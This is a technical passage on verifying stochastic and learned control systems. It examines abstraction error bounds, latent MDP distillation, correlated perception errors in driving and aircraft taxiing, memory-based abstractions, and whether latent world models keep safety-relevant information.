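The widened interval from the previous section guarantees 0.33 when its extremes are known. This is better than the bisimulation bound because the interval's worst case must follow a permitted transition at every step, whereas the bisimulation bound treats any separation of the two copies as if it changed the outcome. Intervals also cover requirements without a deadline. *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Meng and Liu, 2022) proves that the range from an interval model contains the true probability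 for a broad class of such requirements, which earlier papers had claimed without proof. However, an interval model needs a new worst-case calculation for each requirement, while one calculation of ε for the bisimulation bound covers every event within k steps.

### Bounds larger than any possible error

Some published bounds are correct but give no information for realistic numbers. Starre and colleagues quote one, from earlier work by Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues, on the value lost by planning in a merged model. Suppose that states in the same cell differ by at most η in their reward and in their probability of moving to any single cell. With n cells and discount factor γ, the best policy in the merged model loses at most

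(2η + 2γ(n − 1)η) / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy in the real system. For η = 0.01, n = 10 and γ = 0.95, this is 0.191/0.0025, or about 76. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible value of any policy is 1/(1 − γ) = 20. No policy can lose more than 20, so the bound excludes nothing.

The factor n − 1 appears because η limits the difference for each cell separately. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because an error can occur at any step and then affect all later rewards. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, or 5% of the maximum, η would have to be about 0.00013.

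The guarantee that Starre and colleagues proved for the learning algorithm R-MAX has the same weakness over long horizons. The algorithm's return over T steps is within 2ε + 3g of the best possible, where more data can reduce ε but not g. For states with equal rewards,

g = η · n · T(T − 1)/2.

With η = 0.001, ten cells and 100 steps, 3g is about 149, but a policy can collect at most 100 in total.

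### A latent model with measured losses

When the environment is unknown and its states are continuous, an engineer can't calculate w from the transition probabilities. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) measure an average error from data instead.

The method starts with a policy that a neural network has already learned. While this policy runs, the method trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. Each state is compressed into a latent state, a string of 9 to 16 bits, so the latent model has between 512 and 65,536 states. Some bits are reserved for the labels, which guarantees that a latent state never mixes safe and unsafe concrete states as long as the labelling rule is known. Training also produces transition probabilities between latent states, a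 reward for each latent state and action, and a simplified policy that chooses actions based on the latent state. The guarantees apply to this simplified policy, not to the original network.

The model's quality depends on two local losses. The reward loss is the average difference between the real reward and the model's. The transition loss L is the average total variation distance between the real and modeled distributions of the next latent state, given each visited state and action. Both averages use the stationary distribution of the simplified policy in the real environment, which is the share of time the policy spends in each state in the long run.

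A bound on the model's error follows in a few lines. Let D be the average difference between the real and the modelled discounted probability of reaching some set of labelled states. One step contributes an average error of at most L. The error that remains after the step is the same kind of difference at the next state, and its average is again D, because the distribution is stationary. Both parts are discounted once, so D ≤ γ(L + D), and therefore

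D ≤ γL / (1 − γ).

The average bisimulation distance between a state and its latent version has the same bound. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of L is 99.

### Estimating the transition loss

Measuring L directly would require many next states from the same starting state, and a single run of a continuous system almost never returns to exactly the same state. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate a larger quantity that needs only one next state per visit. For each logged step, they subtract from 1 the model's probability for the latent state that came next. They average these values over the T steps of the log.

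Their guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that the estimate is close to its target with high probability. It is within ε of the target with probability at least 1 − δ after

T ≥ ln(4/δ) / 2ε²

steps. For their choice of ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, that is about 33,400 steps. But with γ = 0.99 the bound on D multiplies the estimate by 99, so an error of 0.01 in the loss becomes an error of 0.99 in the final probability. Getting the final figure to within 0.01 would take about 330 million steps. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and consecutive steps of one run are usually correlated, so the real requirement may be higher.

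The larger quantity also includes randomness that the model describes correctly. A perfect three-state model of the pump has a transition loss of 0. But it gives a fresh pump a 0.9 probability of staying fresh, so each step in which the pump stays fresh adds 0.1, and each step in which it wears out adds 0.9. Averaged over the pump's long-run behaviour, the estimate is 0.21, and the bound for γ = 0.99 is 21. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is sensitive to randomness in the model and will often exceed the true loss.

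### Results on control tasks

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. The simplified policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals. The transition loss was between 0.2 and 0.6 for most models. Delgrange and colleagues say these values bound the expected bisimulation distance, but their inequality multiplies the loss by γ/(1 − γ). With a loss of 0.2, the bound is below 1 only if γ is below 0.83.

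The loss was not expected to reach zero, because the encoder can map states that behave differently to the same latent state. One state may always move to a nearby state with the same code, while other states with that code may move out of it. The model then has to represent predictable movement as random. This within-cell variation remains however long the training lasts.

In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) included the local losses directly in the training objective. The earlier version minimised a substitute, which did not guarantee that the losses would fall. The new method produced simplified policies up to ten times faster and generally better models. The researchers then used the latent models to compute the discounted probability of failing at the task. The table lists their results for γ = 0.99 and the bound that each loss implies.

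| Task | Latent states | Estimated transition loss | Implied bound on D | Failure probability in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 38 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53 | 0.035 |

The failure probabilities are exact for the latent models, but the theorem's bounds here don't limit how far they can be from the environment's, since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Some of the estimated loss may come from the estimation method. If so, the true bounds are lower, but how much lower can't be calculated from the published figures.

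The losses are still useful for comparing models, and Delgrange and colleagues used them, along with the reward earned, to choose which model to verify. They also compared the average discounted reward in the environment with the model's prediction from the initial state. The difference ranged from 0.04 for LunarLander, which had the lowest transition loss, to 4.3 for Pendulum. This comparison gives direct evidence about the model's accuracy on average reward, but not on rare failures.

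### Rarely visited states

Even a small transition loss would bound only the average error over the states the policy visits. Suppose pumps wear out with probability 0.001 per step instead of 0.1, and the latent model merges fresh and worn pumps. In the long run, a pump spends 1,000 steps fresh for every five steps worn, so the model learns a failure probability of about 0.001 per running step. The transition loss is only 0.002, which bounds the average error at 0.2 for γ = 0.99. The actual average error is about 0.008. But for a worn pump, the model's discounted failure probability is 0.09, while the true value is 0.95.

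A state that the policy visits once in a million steps may not appear in the log. The PAC guarantee can still hold, because such a state has almost no effect on the average.

Delgrange and colleagues also give a bound for individual states. If s and t share a latent state, their discounted probabilities of reaching the labelled states differ by at most

γL/(1 − γ) · (1/ξ(s) + 1/ξ(t)),

where ξ(s) is the share of time that the policy spends in s. For a worn pump in the example, 1/ξ is about 200, which raises the bound from 0.2 to about 40. In a continuous environment, the policy usually spends no measurable share of its time in any one exact state, so the bound is infinite. The later paper concludes from this inequality that all states with the same latent code behave alike when the losses are small, but that conclusion holds only for states that the policy visits often enough.

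The error bound can also be loose for the initial state, which is usually the state the verifier reports on. If every attempt at a task starts in the same state and lasts 200 steps on average, that state receives one visit in 200. The bound on its error is then 200 times the bound on the average error. With γ = 0.99, the transition loss would have to be below 0.00005 for the initial state's bound to be less than 1.

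A bound on the average error limits how often the system visits states with large errors. If the average error is at most 0.01, then states with an error above 0.1 account for at most 10% of the visits. This is enough for a claim about typical operation, but the dangerous states may all be in that 10%.

A loss defined as the maximum over all states would cover rare states. The DeepMDP framework, on which this work builds, includes such a "global" loss, but Delgrange and colleagues note that it is often infeasible to measure. During training, they replay transitions from rarely used latent states more often, which helps the encoder distinguish situations, but they still average the reported losses over the policy's usual behaviour. An engineer with a simulator can start extra runs in the rare states that matter for safety, such as those with a worn pump, and report the loss there separately.

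## Adding memory or hidden variables when observations leave something out

Splitting cells more finely helps only if the recorded measurements capture the variables that affect the outcome. Suppose a car takes five pictures as it approaches an obstacle, and crashes if its detector misses the obstacle in all five. In tests, the detector misses the obstacle in 10% of pictures. If the misses are independent, the probability of a crash is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. But suppose the detector never fails in clear air and always fails in fog, and one approach in ten is entirely in fog. The detector still misses the obstacle in 10% of pictures, but the probability of a crash is 0.1, which is 10,000 times as high.

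A table of single-picture errors is the same in both cases. From the table alone, we can conclude only that the crash probability lies between 0 and 0.1, because the detector can't miss all five pictures more often than it misses any one of them. More test pictures don't shrink this range, and neither do narrower distance bins, since the fog covers the whole approach. The fog is a hidden state because it affects the future but the model's state doesn't include it.

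Intervals wide enough to cover every concrete state account for the fog, but they give a very loose bound. The miss probability is 0 in clear air and 1 in fog, so the worst-case analysis uses 1 for every picture and computes a crash probability of 1. This bound is valid but doesn't reflect that nine approaches in ten are clear.

### Runs of errors

Many cases fall between independent misses and permanent fog. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) represented a detector's misses as a Markov chain with two states, detecting and missing. This let them set the share of time spent missing separately from the average length of a run of misses. If the detector misses 10% of pictures and a run of misses lasts m pictures on average, the probability of missing five pictures in a row is 0.1 × (1 − 1/m)⁴.

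| Average run of misses | Probability of missing all five pictures |
|---|---|
| 1.1 pictures (independent misses) | 0.00001 |
| 2 pictures | 0.006 |
| 10 pictures | 0.066 |
| 100 pictures | 0.096 |

Piazzoni and colleagues connected their error model to the driving software Apollo in a simulator and tested average gaps of up to ten seconds. They argued that in a fast-changing scene, losing track of an object for a long time may matter more than the average error over the same period.

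Some systems fail only after a longer run of misses. In the scenario that *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses, a tracker (software that remembers objects between pictures) loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the miss rate is 10%, the probability of 14 misses in a row is 10⁻¹⁴ when the misses are independent, but 0.1 when lasting fog causes them all.

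The tracker's own calculations can contain the same mistake. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) gives an example in which a detector that finds an object 95% of the time misses it three times in a row. If the tracker treats the misses as independent, it calculates a probability of 0.11 that the object is still there. If it accounts for the tendency of misses to persist, the probability is 0.875.

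Safety engineers have to connect test results on single images to crashes caused by sequences of errors. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposes a template for this part of a safety argument. The engineer lists the patterns of errors that would cause a crash in each driving scenario, then bounds how often each pattern occurs under each condition that affects perception. The argument then uses single-image error rates, with a separate rate for each condition. For the detector in fog, this would mean one error table for clear air, another for fog, and an estimate of how often fog occurs.

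### An aircraft that steers by camera

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built a Markov model from a single error table. They studied TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The network looks at a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The researchers divided distance into five cells and heading into three, and compared the network's estimates with the truth on 11,108 images. The heading estimates were right 70% of the time:

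| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Each row becomes a set of probabilities. An aircraft heading straight, for example, gets the correct estimate with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675. At every step, the model draws new estimates of distance and heading from the rows for the aircraft's true state. The controller steers left, right or straight ahead based on these estimates, and the aircraft moves to its next cell. The model checker PRISM computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees off line within up to 30 steps.

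The researchers also computed confidence intervals at levels from 95% to 99%, but the computation finished within two hours only for a horizon of 4. They ignored transitions that never occurred in the data, such as reading a left heading as right. That error occurred in none of 2,101 images, but at 95% confidence its probability could still be as high as 0.0014. The intervals also cover only the sampling error in the table, not any dependence between successive errors.

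Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent draws from a distribution that stays fixed over time, and they call relaxing this assumption an important task for future research. They also note that the same position can produce different images in different light and weather. Because the model draws new estimates at each step without regard to the previous ones, it in effect redraws the light and weather each time.

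Their published code shows how this can matter. A centred aircraft heading straight turns right by mistake with probability 0.27, mostly because the network misreads its heading as left. From its new position it turns right again with probability 0.037, and the second turn takes it past the 35-degree limit. Multiplying the two probabilities, which assumes the mistakes are independent, gives 0.01 for this sequence. If the same lighting caused both mistakes, the sequence's probability could be as high as 0.037 under the same table.

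The study also tested a guard that inspects the network's internal activity and rejects images the network is likely to get wrong. After each rejection the system takes another image, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. The guard accepted 82.1% of the test images, so if rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But if low sun caused one rejection, it would probably cause the next one too. If a first rejection were always followed by nine more, the probability of an abort would be 0.179. Aborting is the safe outcome, so if rejections are correlated in this way, the aircraft would be less useful than predicted rather than more dangerous.

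The model also treats errors in distance and heading as independent, although bad light could cause both at once. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) measures the effect of a similar assumption. In its test, a hidden event affected several readings of one scene, while the estimator received the exact error rate of each reading. The estimator reported a set of possible states instead of a single one. This protected it from the correlated errors, but its sets grew to as much as 4.6 times the necessary size. Committing to a single state, as the TaxiNet controller does, worked badly under the same errors.

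### Separate tables for bright and dark

Two years later, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the TaxiNet images by lighting. The network's heading estimates were right for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The researchers built one Markov chain for each kind of light and joined the chains into scenarios, each lasting 20 steps. For comparison, a "pooled" model redraws the lighting at every step. The table gives the highest probability of failure over 40 steps when the aircraft has at least a 0.9 probability of starting centred and straight.

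| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled | Pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is about right as an average, but it is ten times too high for an aircraft in bright light and little more than half the true figure for one in the dark. The three accuracy figures imply that about 57% of the images are dark. If lighting never changed during a run and 57% of runs were dark, the average failure probability would be about 0.43 × 0.030 + 0.57 × 0.551 = 0.33. Persistence changes the average far less here than in the fog example because the aircraft can fail after two bad readings, and two in a row are already common in the pooled model. The independence assumption is least accurate when a failure requires a long run of individually rare errors.

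Watson and colleagues also derived a bound for lighting that changes unpredictably between scenarios. Over k scenarios in any order, the probability of failure is at most

1 − (1 − 0.306)ᵏ,

which is 0.52 for two scenarios and 0.84 for five. The starting distribution must be one from which neither kind of light causes a failure within a single scenario with a probability above 0.306. The bound isn't tight, and the researchers themselves advise readers to take the high failure probabilities with a grain of salt because the models are so simplified.

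Using separate tables for light and dark images removes one hidden variable, but the method still assumes that the lighting and the cell together determine the distribution of the network's estimates, and that each step's estimate is drawn independently from it. If half of the dark images showed a wet taxiway and the network did worse on those, the "dark" table would have the same defect as the pooled one. An expert has to name each condition in advance and collect separate data for it. The chains also use the estimated probabilities without intervals.

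### An environment redrawn at every step

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, do put intervals around their estimates. They build an interval MDP for a camera-guided system and prove a guarantee with two levels: with 95% confidence in the data, say, a run is safe with at least the computed probability. Their description of the system includes the equation

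oₜ = g(sₜ, eₜ), with eₜ drawn from E at each time t,

where oₜ is the camera image, sₜ is the system's state and eₜ stands for everything else that affects the image. The environment E is a distribution, and the system draws a new value from it at every step. To represent fog that lasts, eₜ would have to depend on eₜ₋₁, and the model's state would have to include it. The braking model from the section on widening intervals also treats each detection as a new draw.

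Their experiments satisfy this assumption, so they can't show what happens when it fails. In one, an agent moves towards a target whose position it estimates with random noise. The researchers divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. The verified probability of success from the starting corner was 0.69, and the agent succeeded in all 1,000 real runs. In the other, a network estimates a car's position from images with random pixel noise.

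Peper and colleagues add a check for use in a new environment. It counts the estimates in each tile, computes how likely the new error probabilities are to lie inside the old intervals, and reports the median over the tiles. The median was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four unchanged environments and 0 for ten with a constant offset added to the estimates. The offset persists throughout a run, but the check detects it because the offset changes how often errors occur in each tile. This would not help it detect errors that bunch together without changing in frequency. For example, a test set with fog in 10% of runs has the same expected counts as one with fog in 10% of pictures.

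An engineer can check for bunched misses if the log keeps the pictures in order. If misses are independent, a detector that misses 10% of all pictures also misses 10% of the pictures that follow a miss. In the fog example, it misses 100% of the pictures that follow a miss.

### Longer histories

The same count suggests a repair, which is to let the model's state include recent observations. Suppose the detector misses 82% of pictures in fog and 2% in clear air, and that one approach in ten is foggy. The overall miss rate is again 10%. The true probability of five misses is 0.1 × 0.82⁵ + 0.9 × 0.02⁵ = 0.0371. A model that predicts each picture from the previous ones comes close to this after only two:

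| Earlier pictures in the model's state | Computed probability of five misses |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00001 |
| One | 0.0209 |
| Two | 0.0367 |

Two misses in a row are strong evidence of fog, so the model's prediction for the next picture is nearly correct. A history of observations can help only if the hidden variable affects those observations before the danger arrives. It would not help with a cracked rotor that shows no symptoms until it breaks.

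Using long histories also requires a lot of data. With n possible observations, there are nˡ histories of length ℓ, and Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo (2022), in *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes*, note that a learner typically sees each one too few times for accurate statistics. The engineer therefore wants a short summary of the history that keeps the relevant information.

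For the pump, the time since the last replacement is such a summary. The failure probability rises with age from 0 towards 0.1, but the model learned with the single cell "running" fixes it at 0.067, which is too high for young pumps and too low for old ones. A pump that has run for 20 steps has a 0.60 probability of surviving five more, whereas the learned model gives 0.71. If the engineer replaces "running" with one cell for each age, the model gives the right survival probability for a new pump over any horizon, such as 0.85 for five steps and 0.23 for twenty.

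Recording age also removes the dependence on the replacement schedule. The share of worn pumps among those of a given age is the same whether the staff replace pumps after five steps or only after a failure, as long as they don't use other information, such as a pump's sound, to decide which to replace.

The drawback is that the failure probability at each age must be estimated from that age's data alone. Of the 1,000 pumps in the original log, about 256 reach their twentieth step. The 95% interval for the failure probability in that step runs from about 0.06 to 0.13, a width of about 0.07, compared with 0.008 for the single cell.

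### Beliefs about the hidden state

Age works as a summary because it fixes the probability that the pump is worn. The general theory uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP whose states the agent can't see. In each state s′, the system produces an observation o with a known probability O(o | s′). A hidden Markov model is the version without a choice of actions. The agent keeps a belief b, which gives the probability of each hidden state, and after taking action a and observing o it updates the belief to

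b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σ b(s) · P(s, a, s′), summed over the hidden states s.

The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a running pump, the belief is a single number w, the probability that it is worn. If the pump survives another step, the new value is

w′ = (0.1 · (1 − w) + 0.8 · w) / (1 − 0.2 · w).

After a replacement, w starts at 0, rises to 0.1, 0.17, 0.23 and 0.27, and approaches 0.5. Multiplying w by 0.2 gives the failure probability at each age. The belief has the Markov property even though the log doesn't, because two histories that lead to the same belief have the same future probabilities.

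Ronca and colleagues prove that if a POMDP can reach only finitely many beliefs, mapping each history to its belief turns the process into a finite MDP. A pump that is always replaced after 20 steps has 20 beliefs while running, so the theorem applies. Without a replacement limit, the pump has infinitely many beliefs, but they soon become almost equal. Suppose the engineer keeps separate cells for the first five steps, merges all later ones, and knows that the failure probability per step never exceeds 0.1. A new pump's guaranteed probability of surviving 20 steps is then 0.85 × 0.9¹⁵ = 0.18, not far below the true 0.23.

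The belief calculation requires the hidden probabilities, and a log may not determine them. Suppose a different pump wears out with probability 0.2 per step and, once worn, fails with probability 0.1 per step. Its lifetime has the same distribution as the original pump's, because each lifetime is the sum of two waiting times and their order doesn't affect the total. An engineer therefore couldn't distinguish the two pumps from a log of failures. But a worn pump of the new kind survives five steps with probability 0.59, compared with 0.33 for a worn pump of the original kind. An engineer who fits a hidden Markov model to the log can trust its predictions for a pump of a given age, but not its predictions for worn pumps.

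With memory, the engineer's guarantee therefore covers a pump that has run for a given number of steps, averaged over whether it is worn. Operators without a wear sensor can't distinguish between pumps that have run equally long, so this is usually the guarantee they need. A mechanic who has just heard a pump rattling needs one that takes the rattle into account. Recording age adds nothing for the second-hand pumps from the section on choosing states, because they fail at the same rate at every age.

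### Learning the memory

If nobody knows which summary to use, a program can try to learn one. Ronca and colleagues use an automaton, a finite set of nodes with a rule that moves from one node to the next after each action, observation and reward. The current node serves as the state of an MDP. Their algorithm grows the automaton outwards from the empty history. When new histories lead to a candidate node, the algorithm compares what followed them with what followed the histories at each existing node. It merges the candidate with an existing node if their futures match, and makes it a permanent node if it matches none.

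On the pump log, this procedure would separate states by age without being given the age, but only where the failure probabilities differ enough to detect. The failure probability is 0.0944 in the twentieth step and 0.0950 in the twenty-first. Distinguishing these two steps using only the next outcome would take about 3 million visits to each, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detection, so with any realistic log the algorithm would merge them. The merge does little harm here, but a similar merge could do a lot of harm in a system where two histories differ only in a rare and catastrophic outcome.

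The algorithm comes with a PAC guarantee that the learned policy is close to optimal. The guarantee holds for processes that some finite automaton can represent, and it concerns the average reward from the start of an episode. It doesn't bound the probability of failure from each node, so a verifier would still have to compute intervals for the automaton's transitions from new data. (Latent world models replace the automaton with a neural network's internal state.)

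### A bound for models with memory

Memory also helps when the hidden information is the exact position inside a cell. *Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators* (Banse, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a point that moves around a circle. At each step the point advances by 90 degrees plus a random amount of up to 18 degrees, and the observer sees only which region it is in. Suppose region A₂ covers 240 degrees and region A₁ the other 120. A point near the end of A₂ can be in A₁ at the next step. But a point that has just arrived from A₁ is at most 108 degrees into A₂, and one more step takes it to at most 216, so it will still be in A₂. The previous region therefore helps to predict the next one, even though the exact position has the Markov property.

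In their model, a state is a sequence of the last ℓ cells, so ℓ = 1 gives an ordinary Markov chain. The transition probabilities are those of the real system in its long-run steady state. With n cells, there are up to nˡ⁺¹ transition probabilities. To predict the position at time k, the engineer starts from the probabilities of the first ℓ cells, applies the transitions repeatedly, and adds up the probabilities of all sequences that end in the same cell.

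The main theorem bounds the total variation distance between the true distribution of the exact position at time k and the model's. The bound is the smaller of two quantities. One grows with k, because each step adds an error from treating positions in the same cell alike. The other is

λᵏ⁻ˡ⁺¹ · ‖v₀‖,

where λ is a number below 1 that measures how slowly the system forgets where it started, and ‖v₀‖ is at least 1 and larger the more the starting distribution differs from the steady state. This quantity shrinks with k because the model and the real system settle into the same steady state.

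Banse and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds often exceed 1, the largest possible distance. In their test system, which has two coordinates and random noise, the influence of the starting state fades slowly. Its λ is 0.995, so for ℓ = 1 the shrinking quantity is still at least 0.6 after 100 steps and takes about 600 steps to fall to 0.05.

The measured errors were more encouraging. With 25 cells, increasing ℓ from 1 to 2 and then 3 reduced the error at most time steps. In another comparison, a model with 81 cells and ℓ = 2 did better than one with 729 cells and ℓ = 1, although both have 531,441 transition probabilities. This suggests that an engineer with limited storage may gain more from adding memory than from splitting cells. However, the researchers estimated all these probabilities from a single run of 100,000 steps, so most of the possible transitions in either model never occurred.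 Part of the difference may come from sampling error, which the theorem doesn't cover. Banse and colleagues leave the question of how much data is needed to future work.

The theorem requires the system to have a single steady state that it approaches from any starting state. This rules out the common safety verification technique of treating failure as permanent, so that the probability of having failed by time k equals the probability of being in the failed state at time k. If every run eventually fails, the altered system's only steady state is failure, and the steady-state probabilities of moving between working cells no longer exist. If failure is not treated as permanent, the bound limits the error in the probability of being in danger at time k, but not in the probability of having been in danger earlier.

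The requirement also excludes hidden variables that never change. Suppose some cars in a fleet have a scratched camera lens. Each kind of car has its own steady state, so a single log from a car with an unscratched lens, however long, contains no data about the cars with scratched lenses.

### The worst case over a fixed hidden variable

For a variable that stays fixed during a run, the engineer can build one model for each value and report the worst result. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) defines the corresponding problem for choosing a policy π:

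max over π of the min over environments i of Vᵢ(π),

where Vᵢ(π) is the expected reward in environment i. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, although its observations may gradually reveal it. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) stresses that the definition includes no probabilities for the environments. It also names a special case in which the environments differ only in what the agent observes, which describes fog or a scratched lens well.

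Fixing the hidden variable for a whole run can give a much tighter bound than widening the intervals. Suppose a car crashes only if it misses an obstacle at both long range and short range. In darkness it misses with probability 0.9 at long range and 0.1 at short range, and in low sun these probabilities are swapped. If the misses are independent given the light, the crash probability is 0.09 in either light. A model with widened intervals allows darkness at long range and low sun at short range in the same run, so its upper bound on the crash probability is 0.81.

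This approach doesn't help with the detector that always fails in fog, because the crash probability in the worst environment is 1. To get a lower bound, the engineer needs evidence about how often fog occurs. If weather records support the claim that at most 12% of approaches happen in fog, the bound on crash probability falls from 1 to 0.12. This evidence has to come from outside the table of single-picture errors, and the final confidence level has to account for any uncertainty in it.

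Computing the best policy for such a model is hard. For a fixed number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete even for ordinary POMDPs, so all known methods need exponential time in the worst case. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem remains PSPACE-complete when an adversary chooses the environment, and that with n environments the agent never needs to randomise among more than n deterministic policies. Verifying a fixed controller avoids most of this difficulty, since it only requires solving one Markov chain for each environment on the list.

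## Checking whether a learned latent state keeps the safety information

When the data are camera images, engineers often train a neural network to learn both the state and how it changes. Such a network, called a latent world model, has an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns each image, often together with a summary of earlier ones, into a latent state, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. The predictor takes the latent state and an action and forecasts the next latent state. Training adjusts both parts to bring this forecast closer to the latent state that the encoder computes from the next image. The forecast would be trivial if the encoder gave every image the same latent state, so training also needs another objective, such as reconstructing the image or keeping the latent states spread out.

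Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used a world model to stop a robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag. A spill is hard to define with equations but easy to recognise in a picture, so they trained a classifier ℓ(z) that is positive when the latent state z looks safe and negative when it shows a failure. They then approximated the function

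V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′) ),

where z′ is the predicted next latent state. V(z) is the lowest safety score that the model predicts along the safest path from z. If the robot jerks the bag, a spill may become unavoidable before the first sweet falls, in which case ℓ is still positive but V is already negative. A safety filter checks each action that the robot's ordinary controller proposes. It lets the action through while V is high enough and otherwise substitutes the safest action it can find. Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfect solution would give an assurance only within the robot's learned representation of the world.

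### Two situations with one latent state

The encoder is a learned abstraction map. It groups concrete states that share a latent state into sets, which this literature calls fibres. A filter that receives only the latent state and the proposed action must therefore give the same answer for every state in a fibre. If the action is safe in one of those states and unsafe in another, the filter is wrong about at least one of them, however well it is trained. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) point out in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that the same limit applies to anything else computed from the latent state and the action, including monitors for prediction errors.

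Safety information can be lost when the sensors turn the concrete state x into an observation g(x), or when the encoder E turns that observation into the latent state E(g(x)). No encoder can separate two concrete states that produce the same observation, as with the pump that wears inside its casing. If the observations differ but the latent states are the same, the encoder has discarded the difference, and a new encoder can recover it from the same images. For example, an encoder that ignores colour could miss the rust on a pump even though the camera shows it.

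An encoder can discard important information even when training has gone perfectly. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, proved this for a common training method that forecasts the next latent state and keeps the latent states spread out. Suppose a machine has two coordinates, s and g, and each step with action a changes them to

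s′ = 0.5s + a and g′ = 1.1g + a.

An encoder that keeps only s can predict its next latent state exactly. If s is normally distributed, rescaling it also satisfies the requirement on spread. The training loss is then as low as possible, even though the latent state contains no information about g. Unless the controller corrects it, g grows by 10% per step, so an initial error of 1 in g becomes 117 after 50 steps.

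Toso and colleagues add a task in which the network reconstructs a sequence of actions from the first and last latent states. For two actions a₁ and a₂, the change in s gives 0.5a₁ + a₂ and the change in g gives 1.1a₁ + a₂, so the network needs both coordinates to recover both actions. They prove that, for linear systems with sufficiently varied actions, exact reconstruction requires the encoder to keep everything the actions can influence within the length of the sequence. The proof does not cover hazards that the actions cannot influence, such as fog or a fixed obstacle.

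### Hot wax and hidden rice

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested what happens when the sensors are inadequate. In the first task, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. An ordinary camera shows melting but not temperature, which an infrared camera shows directly. The researchers trained one world model on ordinary images and another on both kinds, then built a safety filter on each. The robot's normal controller left the pan on the hotplate, so safety depended on the filter. In 20 trials, the filter using only ordinary images failed to lift the pan 85% of the time, while the filter that also used infrared lifted it every time.

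A simulation suggests how such a filter can fail. A vehicle heated up inside a hot zone, but the camera showed the damage only after the vehicle left. The camera-only filter learned to stop the vehicle inside the zone, where it overheated but the camera never showed the damage. With infrared, the filter learned to drive the vehicle out.

In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill once it had happened, but not whether the bottle held any rice. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap. They call the wax problem an estimation gap, because there the camera can't show whether the current state is safe. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill a probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also received readings from a touch sensor on the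 robot's finger made this mistake only once.

### Why accuracy conceals the gap

To find an estimation gap before deployment, Kim and colleagues measure how much an observation X reduces the uncertainty about the safety label Y. With H again standing for entropy, the measure is

( H(Y) − H(Y | X) ) / H(Y).

The score is 0 if the observation contains no information about safety and 1 if it fully determines safety. Training a linear classifier on the encoder's output gives an estimate of this score. For the wax, the camera scored 0.221 and infrared scored 0.801.

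The camera looked much better when compared on the classifier's accuracy, which was 0.870 for the camera and 0.969 for infrared. But the published figures for infrared imply that at most about 13% of the test images were unsafe, so a classifier that labeled every image safe would have been right at least 87% of the time, matching the camera. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe images and the accuracy on unsafe ones, was 0.626 for the camera and 0.983 for infrared. Together, the camera's two accuracy figures imply that its classifier detected only about a third of the unsafe images.

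The information measure gives only a lower bound, because the linear classifier may fail to use information that is present. It is also computed from the encoder's output, so a low score does not show whether the sensor failed to capture the information or the encoder dropped it. To investigate, an engineer can train a new network to predict the safety labels from the raw images. If it succeeds, the old encoder dropped the information, but failure would not prove that the images lack it. The wax results also come from a dataset of only 40 runs, a tenth of which the researchers used for the final evaluation.

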